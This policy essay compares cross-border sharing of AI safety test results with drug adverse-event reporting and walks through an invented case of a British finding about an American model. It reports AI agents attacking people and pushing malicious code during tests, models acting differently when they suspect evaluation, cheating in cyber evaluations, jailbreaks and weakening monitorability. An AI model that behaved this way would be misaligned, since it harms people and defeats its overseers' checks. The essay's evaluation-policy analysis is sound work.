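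Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose that AI developers and users report failures and harms to a common system, as doctors and patients do for drugs. They argue that many risks depend on how people use a model and may appear only after release, so earlier tests cannot catch them. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the same researchers, adds that such a system could start small and would not need a large new agency. It cites social media, where companies had no duty to monitor harms systematically and governments learned about them only in a crisis.

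Their case is strong for harms that occur in use, because testing can miss them, much as a trial of 3,000 patients can miss a rare reaction. It applies less to sharing test findings, because the reports they want begin with real-world failures. The two kinds of evidence could still support each other. If a test shows that a model can deceive its operator, a government would know to look for deception in users' reports, and testers could use a cluster of reports to decide what to try next.

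People may not send the reports. Most adverse drug reactions go unreported, but Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator. This is probably because pilots usually notice a bird strike and know which form to fill in. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files may report it almost as reliably, but if a chatbot slowly talks someone into a bad decision, that person may never realise there was anything to report.

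Punishment can also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim looked at nine industries, including pharmaceuticals, aviation and nuclear power, and found that few reporting systems try both to learn from failures and to hold companies responsible for them. A voluntary report that helps engineers prevent an accident could also expose its sender to a fine. Aviation reduces this risk partly by running separate channels, with at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, mechanics, controllers and others. A government that wants AI companies to report candidly and also wants to hold them accountable may likewise need two systems.

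Small countries also have less power to demand reports. Drug companies accept reporting duties because they cannot sell without a licence, and the EU can impose duties on AI developers because few of them would give up such a large market. If Kenya demanded reports on its own, a developer might not offer the model there. A common form sent to every participating government at once would make compliance cheaper, much as the shared electronic format does for drugs.

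### 3. The product is the same everywhere

A tablet bought in Tokyo normally has the same active ingredient as the same company's tablet in Toronto, so Japanese regulators can learn about the pills their own patients take from Canadian evidence. Medicines made in living cells are one exception, because small changes in manufacturing can alter them. This is why, under EU law, reports of reactions to these medicines should include the brand name and batch number.

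One AI product name can cover several different systems. A company may update the model, change its filters, or give some customers abilities that others lack. In September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 ran in AISI's July tests without the cyber safeguards that the company puts on general-release models such as Fable 5.

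A finding can also go out of date quickly. AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. A foreign government that applied the older result to the newer model would greatly underestimate how hard that model is to jailbreak.

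Critics of the comparison with medicines have a good point here. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell find drug-style licensing a poor fit for frontier AI, partly because it is hard to say what the regulated product is, the harms are deeply uncertain, and many parties can build or modify a model. They are discussing approval before sale, which is more demanding than an exchange of warnings. A licensing authority must decide exactly what it is allowing, whereas a warning can be useful even if the product later changes, as long as the recipient knows what the tester tested.

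The best reply is to separate the model from the product. A model's abilities come mainly from its weights, the numbers that training produces, while filters and access rules belong to the service around the model. A tester could report the exact version, the date, the tools, the computing limit and which safeguards were on, just as a doctor records a drug's batch number. If the company later tightens a filter, the finding about the weights still holds, and only the finding about the filter needs retesting.

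Open-weight models complicate the premise. Unmodified copies are identical, more so than any two batches of a drug, so AISI's results for DeepSeek V4-Pro apply to the same file in Nairobi, where Kenyan testers can repeat the work without asking a company for access. But users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the file. Thalidomide stayed in some pharmacies long after its withdrawal, but the pills eventually ran out, which copies of a model never do. The developer therefore has its only real chance to keep a dangerous open model out of circulation before release, and warnings issued afterwards mainly help people defend themselves.

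### 4. Evidence accumulates from many users

The Uppsala database is useful because millions of people take medicines and some of their doctors report suspected side effects. An AI test finding may come from only a few runs of a model that nobody outside the developer and the testers has used. Applying a calculation designed for millions of reports to such a finding would be a mistake.

Unreleased models are more like drugs in trials, which have separate rules under medicines law. In the United States, section 312.32 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets safety-reporting deadlines for the trial's sponsor, usually the drug company.

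| What the sponsor must report | Deadline | A rough equivalent in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected suspected reaction that kills someone or threatens a life | 7 days | An agent leaves its test and shuts down a hospital's computers |
| Another serious and unexpected suspected reaction | 15 days | An agent leaves its test and damages a company's systems |
| A clinically important rise in the rate of a known serious reaction | 15 days | A new version breaks out of tests more often than the last |
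| Animal or laboratory findings that suggest a significant risk to people | 15 days | A model shows in a closed test that it can plan an attack |

The rule on laboratory results is the closest match to AI test findings. If a drug causes birth defects in rabbits, the sponsor must tell the FDA even if no patient has had an affected baby. So medicines law already requires reports of dangers that haven't yet harmed any person, which the newer laws on AI incidents mostly do not.

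The sponsor must send these reports to the FDA and to every doctor it supplies with the drug for trials. EU law sets the same 7- and 15-day deadlines for unexpected serious reactions, including those at a trial's foreign sites. Applied to AI, the rule about doctors would require a developer to warn all of a model's outside testers when one of them had a problem. Such a warning could have helped other institutes during AISI's July incident.

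The American rule also specifies when a sponsor must report a single case. Severe liver injury qualifies because it is uncommon and doctors know that drugs often cause it. But if elderly patients in a heart trial have heart attacks, the sponsor reports them as a suspected reaction only when a comparison shows more heart attacks in the group taking the drug.

A few cases can be enough to show that a drug is dangerous. In a London trial in March 2006, six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody developed by the German company TeGenero, and two received a placebo. Within a day all six had multiple organ failure, while the two on placebo were well. Healthy young men almost never fall ill this way by chance, so no larger sample was needed to link the illness to the drug.

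Much the same is true when testers find a dangerous capability. If a model builds a working cyberattack in one run out of ten, and the testers have checked that the solution wasn't available in the test environment, they know the model can do it. They don't have to ask whether something else caused the success, as a doctor does when a patient faints after taking a drug. But they can't estimate the rate precisely, because one success in ten runs gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 45 per cent.

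A low rate may offer little reassurance when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 100, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance, by the same calculation that underlies the rule of three.

Testers need many runs under the same conditions to judge how often a model ignores its instructions or whether a new version is better than the last. But they can repeat a test hundreds of times in a week, which no drug trial can do with a patient.

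However, the comparison with trials has two important weaknesses. A regulator must approve a drug trial, so it knows the drug exists before anyone takes it, whereas a developer can train and test a powerful model without a foreign government knowing. Trial participants have also agreed to take a risk, but the software maintainer whom AISI's agents pressed to accept malicious code had not.

### 5. Authorities trust each other's methods

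Medicines regulators share guidelines on how to run trials, inspect the hospitals and factories involved, and can ask to see the underlying records. They don't always trust trial results. For example, the FDA ordered a recount of the heart attacks in the rosiglitazone trial. But the recount was possible, and both sides of the argument understood what it measured.

AI testers have less to rely on than drug regulators when they compare results. Two competent institutes can get different results from the same model because one gives it better tools or more computing time. A single institute's test conditions can also change over time. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.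 If an agent now scores lower than a similar one did in June, that may be partly because it can no longer look things up freely.

An AI model may recognise from its surroundings that it is being tested, and may then act differently. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Drug testing does not have this problem, because a patient's liver reacts to a drug in the same way whether or not the patient knows about the trial.

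Measurements of evaluation awareness can be confusing because they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored high for it, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. These figures are compatible because AISI's covers any case in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic's high score requires signs inside the model that awareness of a test shaped something it did. Two governments that each received only one of the figures would form rather different impressions.

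Neither percentage shows how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 43 per cent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 1.14 per cent of runs, or about 11 in 1,000. If it suspects 96 per cent, they will see misbehaviour in 0.08 per cent of runs, and may well find no case in 1,000.

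Suspecting a test can also make a model look worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. If a model attacks only because it thinks nobody is real, a test could exaggerate how it would behave outside the test. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

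That recommendation seems right, partly because an agent that wrongly decides its victims are imaginary is dangerous whatever its motives. The recommendation also means that alarming findings deserve more trust than reassuring ones. A partner institute can reasonably act on a report that a model attacked someone in a test, but it should be much slower to relax because a model behaved well.

Even experts with access to the same incident can disagree about what it means. AISI and Anthropic separately analysed the July incident. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested.

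Such disputes may get harder to settle. Testers often read the text in which a model plans its actions and use a second model to look for problems in it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, based on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make this oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

Some findings need very little trust because the recipient can check them. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it forges signatures. Another result, a subtle speed-up of an attack on the widely used cipher AES,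 was much harder to check. A machine-checked proof can help, but an expert still has to confirm that it proves the right statement. Institutes that want their partners to act quickly should send something the partner can run, where it is safe to do so.

### 6. Telling a partner does not help an attacker

If the FDA tells the EMA that a drug makes people faint, the information is almost useless to criminals. But an AI test finding can show people how to cause harm. Anyone who learns a successful jailbreak can use it to misuse the model, and a transcript in which a model plans an attack may contain the plan.

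In the hardest case so far, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately tested unreleased models and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described this in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so updating one product's software will not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. According to Constantin, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

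Anthropic had treated other discoveries differently. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it published results on HAWK and a weakened form of AES, noting that neither affected any system in use. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, after showing it to outside cryptographers and the US government. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the company believed the attack had no practical consequences for today's security.

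The case for open publication is strong for results like these. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking codes, because the world is now choosing replacements for its old ones. If a flaw becomes public before banks adopt a method, they can avoid adopting it. But publishing a flaw in a method that banks already use could expose them for years while they replace it.

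Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, takes account of this difference. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, calls responsible disclosure essential when a discovery could threaten systems in use and defenders need time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research itself, as the Trump administration had reportedly asked the companies to do. Nobody can assume, she writes, that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field as well as a scientific one.)

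The joint statement supports her point about containment. If two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other, a third laboratory, perhaps a Chinese one, may soon do the same. Secrecy therefore gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027, while the highest-priority British systems have until the end of 2030. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and upgrading afterwards cannot protect those messages.

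*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the finding from its American partner through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. The centre kept its existing timetable, whereas the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. Britain therefore got an early warning about the work of American models and decided for itself how to respond, much as a medicines regulator would. However, the warning came through the intelligence services, and there is no public sign that the agreement between AISI and its American counterpart played any part.

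Pistillo and Stix recommended roughly this two years earlier. They want testing institutes to use the methods allied governments already use to exchange secrets, including a marking that would allow a document to be released only to cleared staff at other institutes. They also suggest "tearlines", an intelligence practice in which the sender detaches a short, less secret version of a report that gives the recipient enough information to act but leaves out sources and methods. For a weakness in encryption, the short version might name only the algorithm to replace and a date, since a bank can change its software without knowing how the attack works.

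A recipient can sometimes verify a finding even if the sender leaves out the method, though doing so is harder. If the sender has a complete attack, the recipient could create a secret key and challenge the sender to forge a signature for it. A successful forgery would prove that the attack works without revealing the method. This test would not have settled the recent case, because the companies had apparently not carried out a full attack, but a demonstration on much smaller keys might have been good evidence.

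The risk of a leak rises quickly as more governments receive a finding. If each recipient has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking it, the overall risk is 2 per cent with one partner, 17 per cent with the nine other members of the International Network, and 97 per cent with the 178 member countries of the WHO's drug programme. The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the risk would grow with the number of recipients at any realistic figure. A pooled database modelled on Uppsala's would therefore be a poor place to store the details of an attack.

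Classified channels leave out most countries. Kenya and Singapore belong to the International Network but not to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and their banks may well depend on the same algorithms. Both countries had to rely mainly on the public warning of 2 December, which did not describe the problem. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several common encryption methods without saying that anyone had weakened them. Many people also confused the secret discovery with Anthropic's lattice paper, published two days before.

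The result was a week of public confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Medicines regulators reduce this kind of confusion by preparing their announcements together. American and British officials could have agreed in advance on one short explanation of how the two discoveries differed, without giving attackers any new information.

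### 7. States do not treat the product as a strategic asset

Governments want their drug companies to prosper, but they seldom regard a medicine as a source of national power. When they do, cooperation can suffer. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine to Australia because Europe was short of it. But during the same weeks, regulators kept sharing reports of blood clots after that vaccine, which suggests that countries can compete for a product and still warn each other about it.

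Influenza is a less comforting example because Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories around the start of 2007. It had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. WHO members did not agree on a framework for sharing both the viruses and the benefits until 2011. Countries that supply AI test findings might also stop if they get no early access or protection in return.

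Frontier models are much closer to being strategic assets than drugs are. The White House briefly tried to keep new American models from British testers, and American intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption, according to Constantin. A model's dangerous abilities may also be useful to a government. The NSA, for example, protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used cryptography is both a threat and an opportunity for it. A government that could exploit such a finding has a reason to keep it secret, which medicines regulators don't have when they find a side effect.

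The American government faces a related choice when its agencies discover a software flaw. Under a formal procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, they weigh whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Constantin reports that in the encryption case, the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies expected but kept the details secret.

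States have also exchanged warnings about technology that they guard far more closely than AI. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which obliges a country to tell others when an accident could spread significant radiation across a border. Wei and Heim describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency also runs separate incident-reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Neither the convention nor these systems require a government to explain its reactor designs or its weapons.

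An agreement of that kind could work for some AI findings. If an agent escapes from a test and starts attacking computers in other countries, its home government gains little from keeping quiet and could tell even a rival what to look for and how to block it. But if a test shows that a model is good at breaking codes, the government that learns of it first may want to use that skill, so sharing the finding will probably depend on long-standing alliances.

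## A worked example: a British finding about an American model

An invented case can show how far AI testers could follow the steps medicines regulators take with a safety signal, and where today's rules would stop them. The model, the tests and the governments' responses are invented, and the deadlines are proposals. Statements with a named source describe real events.

Suppose AISI gets early access to an American model, places it in a simulated company network and tells it to take control. The model succeeds in 18 of 60 runs, or 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 20 to 43 per cent. Its predecessor succeeded in 4 of 60 runs under the same conditions, with an interval of about 3 to 16 per cent. If the two models were equally capable, a gap this large would appear about once in a thousand comparisons. The developer plans to release the new model 30 days after AISI finishes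 its runs.

Real models have already done something similar. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Nobody defends that network, and several other models have since completed the attack, so one more success there would hardly justify a warning. The invented network in this example therefore has software that detects careless intruders and shuts them out. AISI also needs more than ten runs, because 3 successes in 10 are compatible with any true success rate from about 11 to 60 per cent.

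### What the report would contain

AI testers have no agreed reporting format like the one national centres use for adverse reactions. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, reports that the International Network and its industry guests left open what testers should share and how flexible a report template should be.

In the proposed form below, "every partner" means each government that has promised AISI confidentiality, and "a few" means the developer, CAISI and any other institute that will repeat the test.

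| Field | Invented entry | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | Can the model take over a defended company network without help? Yes, in some runs | Every partner |
| Model | Developer, exact version, hosting company, test dates | A few until release, then every partner |
| Safeguards | Off in the 60 runs; on in 20 more, none of them successful | Every partner |
| Tools | A command line and common security software, no open internet | Every partner |
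| Elicitation effort | Three engineers for two weeks, up to 100 million tokens a run, highest reasoning setting | Every partner |
| Runs and baseline | 18 of 60, against 4 of 60 for the predecessor | Every partner |
| Doubts | Interval of 20 to 43 per cent; the model mentioned being tested in 11 runs | Every partner |
| Confidence | High that the model can do this, low about how often | Every partner |
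| Tester's interests | The developer can end AISI's early access | Every partner |
| Defence | Which common weaknesses to fix first | Every partner |
| Method | Prompts, code, network layout and full transcripts | A few |

The result in the safeguards entry, no successes in 20 runs, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent. The filters may be working, but AISI has not shown that they are.

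Someone could learn the attack from the last row, so it goes only to the few who need it to repair the model or repeat the test. The other partners then have to take AISI's word for part of the finding. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, recommends that an outside party attest to details too dangerous to publish. CAISI could do this by confirming, in a sentence or two, that it has read the transcripts and that they support the result.

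Experts differ on how widely findings should be shared. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's testing institute, distinguishes between the public, developers, and trusted bodies such as governments. It suggests that testers could securely send even successful jailbreak methods to members of the Network. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also has three tiers, but allows wider sharing only when there is high confidence that it is safe. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) would by default withhold results from the Network until release, but adds that a bilateral exchange with a trusted ally might still be useful.

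The proposed form is an exception to Thurnherr's default. Every partner gets the result early, but without the developer's name or the method. Few companies build such models, so recipients could probably guess the name, and the developer still bears some commercial risk. In return, the partners get about three weeks to strengthen their defences.

Most of these fields match *Best Practice*, the guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026. It asks testers to record the model's version and host, the state of its safeguards, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts and the statistical uncertainty. It also asks for the exact version of the test code and any settings the testers tried and dropped. These last two items belong in the restricted attachment.

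However, the guidance formally excludes tests of agents, tests of safeguards and the interpretation of results. The invented test involves an agent, and the "confidence" entry is an interpretation. Many of the practices still apply to agents, and AISI says the Network will give agents particular attention in its next guidance.

The guidance also tells testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. Suppose AISI tried five prompts, each with a true success rate of 20 per cent, ran each one 60 times and reported only the best result. The reported rate would average about 26 per cent. AISI should therefore adjust its prompts on a different simulated network and then run the 60 reported attempts without further changes.

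### Thirty days from the test to the release

The clock starts when AISI finishes its runs.

| Step | Proposed deadline | What could stop it now |
|---|---|---|
| AISI gets the model and tests it | Before day 0 | The developer refuses access, or the White House asks it to wait |
| A second team checks the result | Day 3 | Probably nothing |
| AISI tells the developer | Day 4 | Nothing |
| AISI sends partners a confidential notice | Day 7 | AISI's contract with the developer, or a missing confidentiality arrangement |
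| The partners hold a joint call | Day 14 | Testers have no known regular call for such findings |
| Each government decides | Day 21 | Britain cannot order a delay |
| Governments publish their reasons | Day 30 | The same contract; no rule requires an explanation |
| Testers examine the model again | 90 days after release | The developer can end AISI's special access |

Another 17-day interruption in access, like the one in September 2026, would leave AISI 13 days between the end of its tests and the release, so the joint call would come a day too late.

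A second team, which took no part in the original test, reads the transcripts of all 18 successes. It looks especially for cheating, such as reading the answer from a file left in the test environment instead of breaking in. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The team also repeats the test ten times from a clean copy. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, the chance of no successes in ten runs is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. Ten runs are therefore enough to check that the attack is possible, but not to measure its success rate.

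AISI sends the full report to the developer, which has three days to correct factual mistakes. The developer can start work on its filters immediately but cannot delay the notice to governments. These deadlines are too slow if an agent has already acted against real people, as agents did in AISI's July incident. In that case, AISI should phone the developer, and any institute that might be running the same model, on the day it finds out.

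Drug companies must meet the same seven-day limit when an unexpected reaction threatens the life of someone in a trial. The finding is most likely to stop before it reaches partner governments, because the 2024 memorandum between Britain and the United States does not override AISI's contracts. AISI would need a clause in each contract allowing it to send the short notice without the developer's consent. Since access is voluntary, a developer could refuse to sign, and AISI would then have to either agree to keep its findings confidential or give up testing the model early.

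**The call.** CAISI repeats the test in the week after the notice. On the call, which could follow the Pharmacovigilance Cluster's working rules, each government also says what it expects to do.

**Decisions.** AISI advises the developer to restrict the model for the first month to companies that defend networks, and the National Cyber Security Centre tells British organisations what to fix. American officials accept a general release with filters because they want companies to start finding their own weaknesses quickly. The EU AI Office asks for the developer's own test results and may require stronger safeguards once the model is on sale. British and American officials have the same evidence but give different weight to attackers and defenders. The developer will probably follow the American position, since Britain can only advise.

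Each government gives its partners at least 24 hours' notice, then publishes a page on the day of release explaining its decision and why others decided differently. AISI already publishes findings that American companies may dislike, so this would mostly make Britain's existing practice more predictable.

An update to the model should bring the 90-day follow-up forward. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that the earlier one had failed.

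### When CAISI gets a lower score

CAISI repeats the test before the call, and the model succeeds in 9 of 60 runs. That is 15 per cent, with an interval of about 8 to 26 per cent, or half of AISI's rate. The usual test for a difference between two proportions divides the gap by the error expected if both rates were really the same:

z = (0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/60 + 1/60)) ≈ 1.97

The conventional threshold is 1.96, so the difference is barely statistically significant. With a common correction for small samples, z falls to 1.75 and the difference is no longer significant. This evidence is too weak to justify announcing a disagreement or ruling one out.

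The institutes should begin by comparing how much compute each allowed the model. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a model's successes are still increasing when testers stop it, its score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

Suppose AISI allowed 100 million tokens a run and CAISI allowed 50 million. AISI's logs show that 7 of its 18 successes came after the first 50 million. At CAISI's limit, AISI would therefore have counted 11 successes in 60, against CAISI's 9, and z drops to about 0.5. Most of the apparent disagreement disappears without a single new run. (This works only if the agents did not know their limits, because an agent that knew it had less to spend might work differently.)

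If the budgets had been the same, the institutes would next check that they had tested the same version from the same host, since the same model can have different abilities on different hosts. They would also compare tools, prompts and the definition of success, and count how often the model refused the task. Finally, they would look at where runs failed. If most of CAISI's failed runs stopped at the same step, a fault in its copy of the network would be a more likely cause than a weaker model.

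Institutes have resolved a difference this way before. In a pilot exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gave an open model, Llama-3.1 405B, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 89.9 per cent in Singapore's test, 94.8 in Britain's and 96.4 in America's. The three institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to token limits and to how their software picked out the model's answers, and Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

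On a reading test in the same exercise, the American institute got a score of 82.7 and the British institute got 73.3. The scores differed because the Americans had put more work into their prompts, not because either institute had made a mistake. For a dangerous capability, the higher of two such scores usually matters more, because attackers will also look for prompts that work.

If the logs do not explain the difference, each institute should run the other's code. They will also need more runs. Even if the true rates under the two set-ups were 30 and 15 per cent, the institutes would find a significant difference only about half the time with 60 runs each, and about 80 per cent of the time with 120 runs each.

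The warning should go out before this work is finished. An attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97 per cent chance of at least one success at AISI's rate and an 80 per cent chance at CAISI's. Either chance is high enough to justify telling network defenders to prepare, and the notice can give the two counts.

The difference matters more for the claim that the new model is much better than the older model. CAISI's 9 successes are not significantly more than the older model's 4 in AISI's test, but those results come from different set-ups, so CAISI should test the older model in its own set-up. If the older model succeeds in 2 of CAISI's 60 runs, both institutes will have found the same 4.5-fold increase.

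### If the model is already public

Now suppose the developer had released the model's weights openly before AISI tested it. The access problem would disappear, because AISI could download the model even if the developer or the White House objected. So would the contract problem, because AISI would have promised the developer nothing about its results. AISI could share the finding and the model's name with every partner as soon as the second team had checked it.

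But it is too late to delay the release. Because users can remove the safeguards, the form should report results both for the model as downloaded and for a copy retrained not to refuse requests. The developer can still ask companies that host the model to add filters. The licence for Kimi K3's weights requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with its maker, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Such agreements could require filters, but the filters would not stop a criminal who runs a private copy.

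The timetable should therefore be much shorter, with the second team's check and the notice to partners on day 2, a call about defences on day 3 and a public warning by day 5. The warning would name the model and its success rate but leave out the transcripts. Defenders need to know what they are facing, and although publicity may attract some attackers to the model, others will discover its abilities by trying it.

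Testers have not always been that quick. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as open weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment 22 days later. Testers had a better opportunity with Kimi K3, because its maker offered it as a service on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. NIST published the joint British and American assessment on 23 July. The model had completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, and its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but the weights still came out afterwards.

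Eleven days is too short for the 30-day procedure but long enough for the five-day version if testers start at once. They should use the five-day version whenever a developer announces an open-weight release, because a warning can still persuade the developer to wait.
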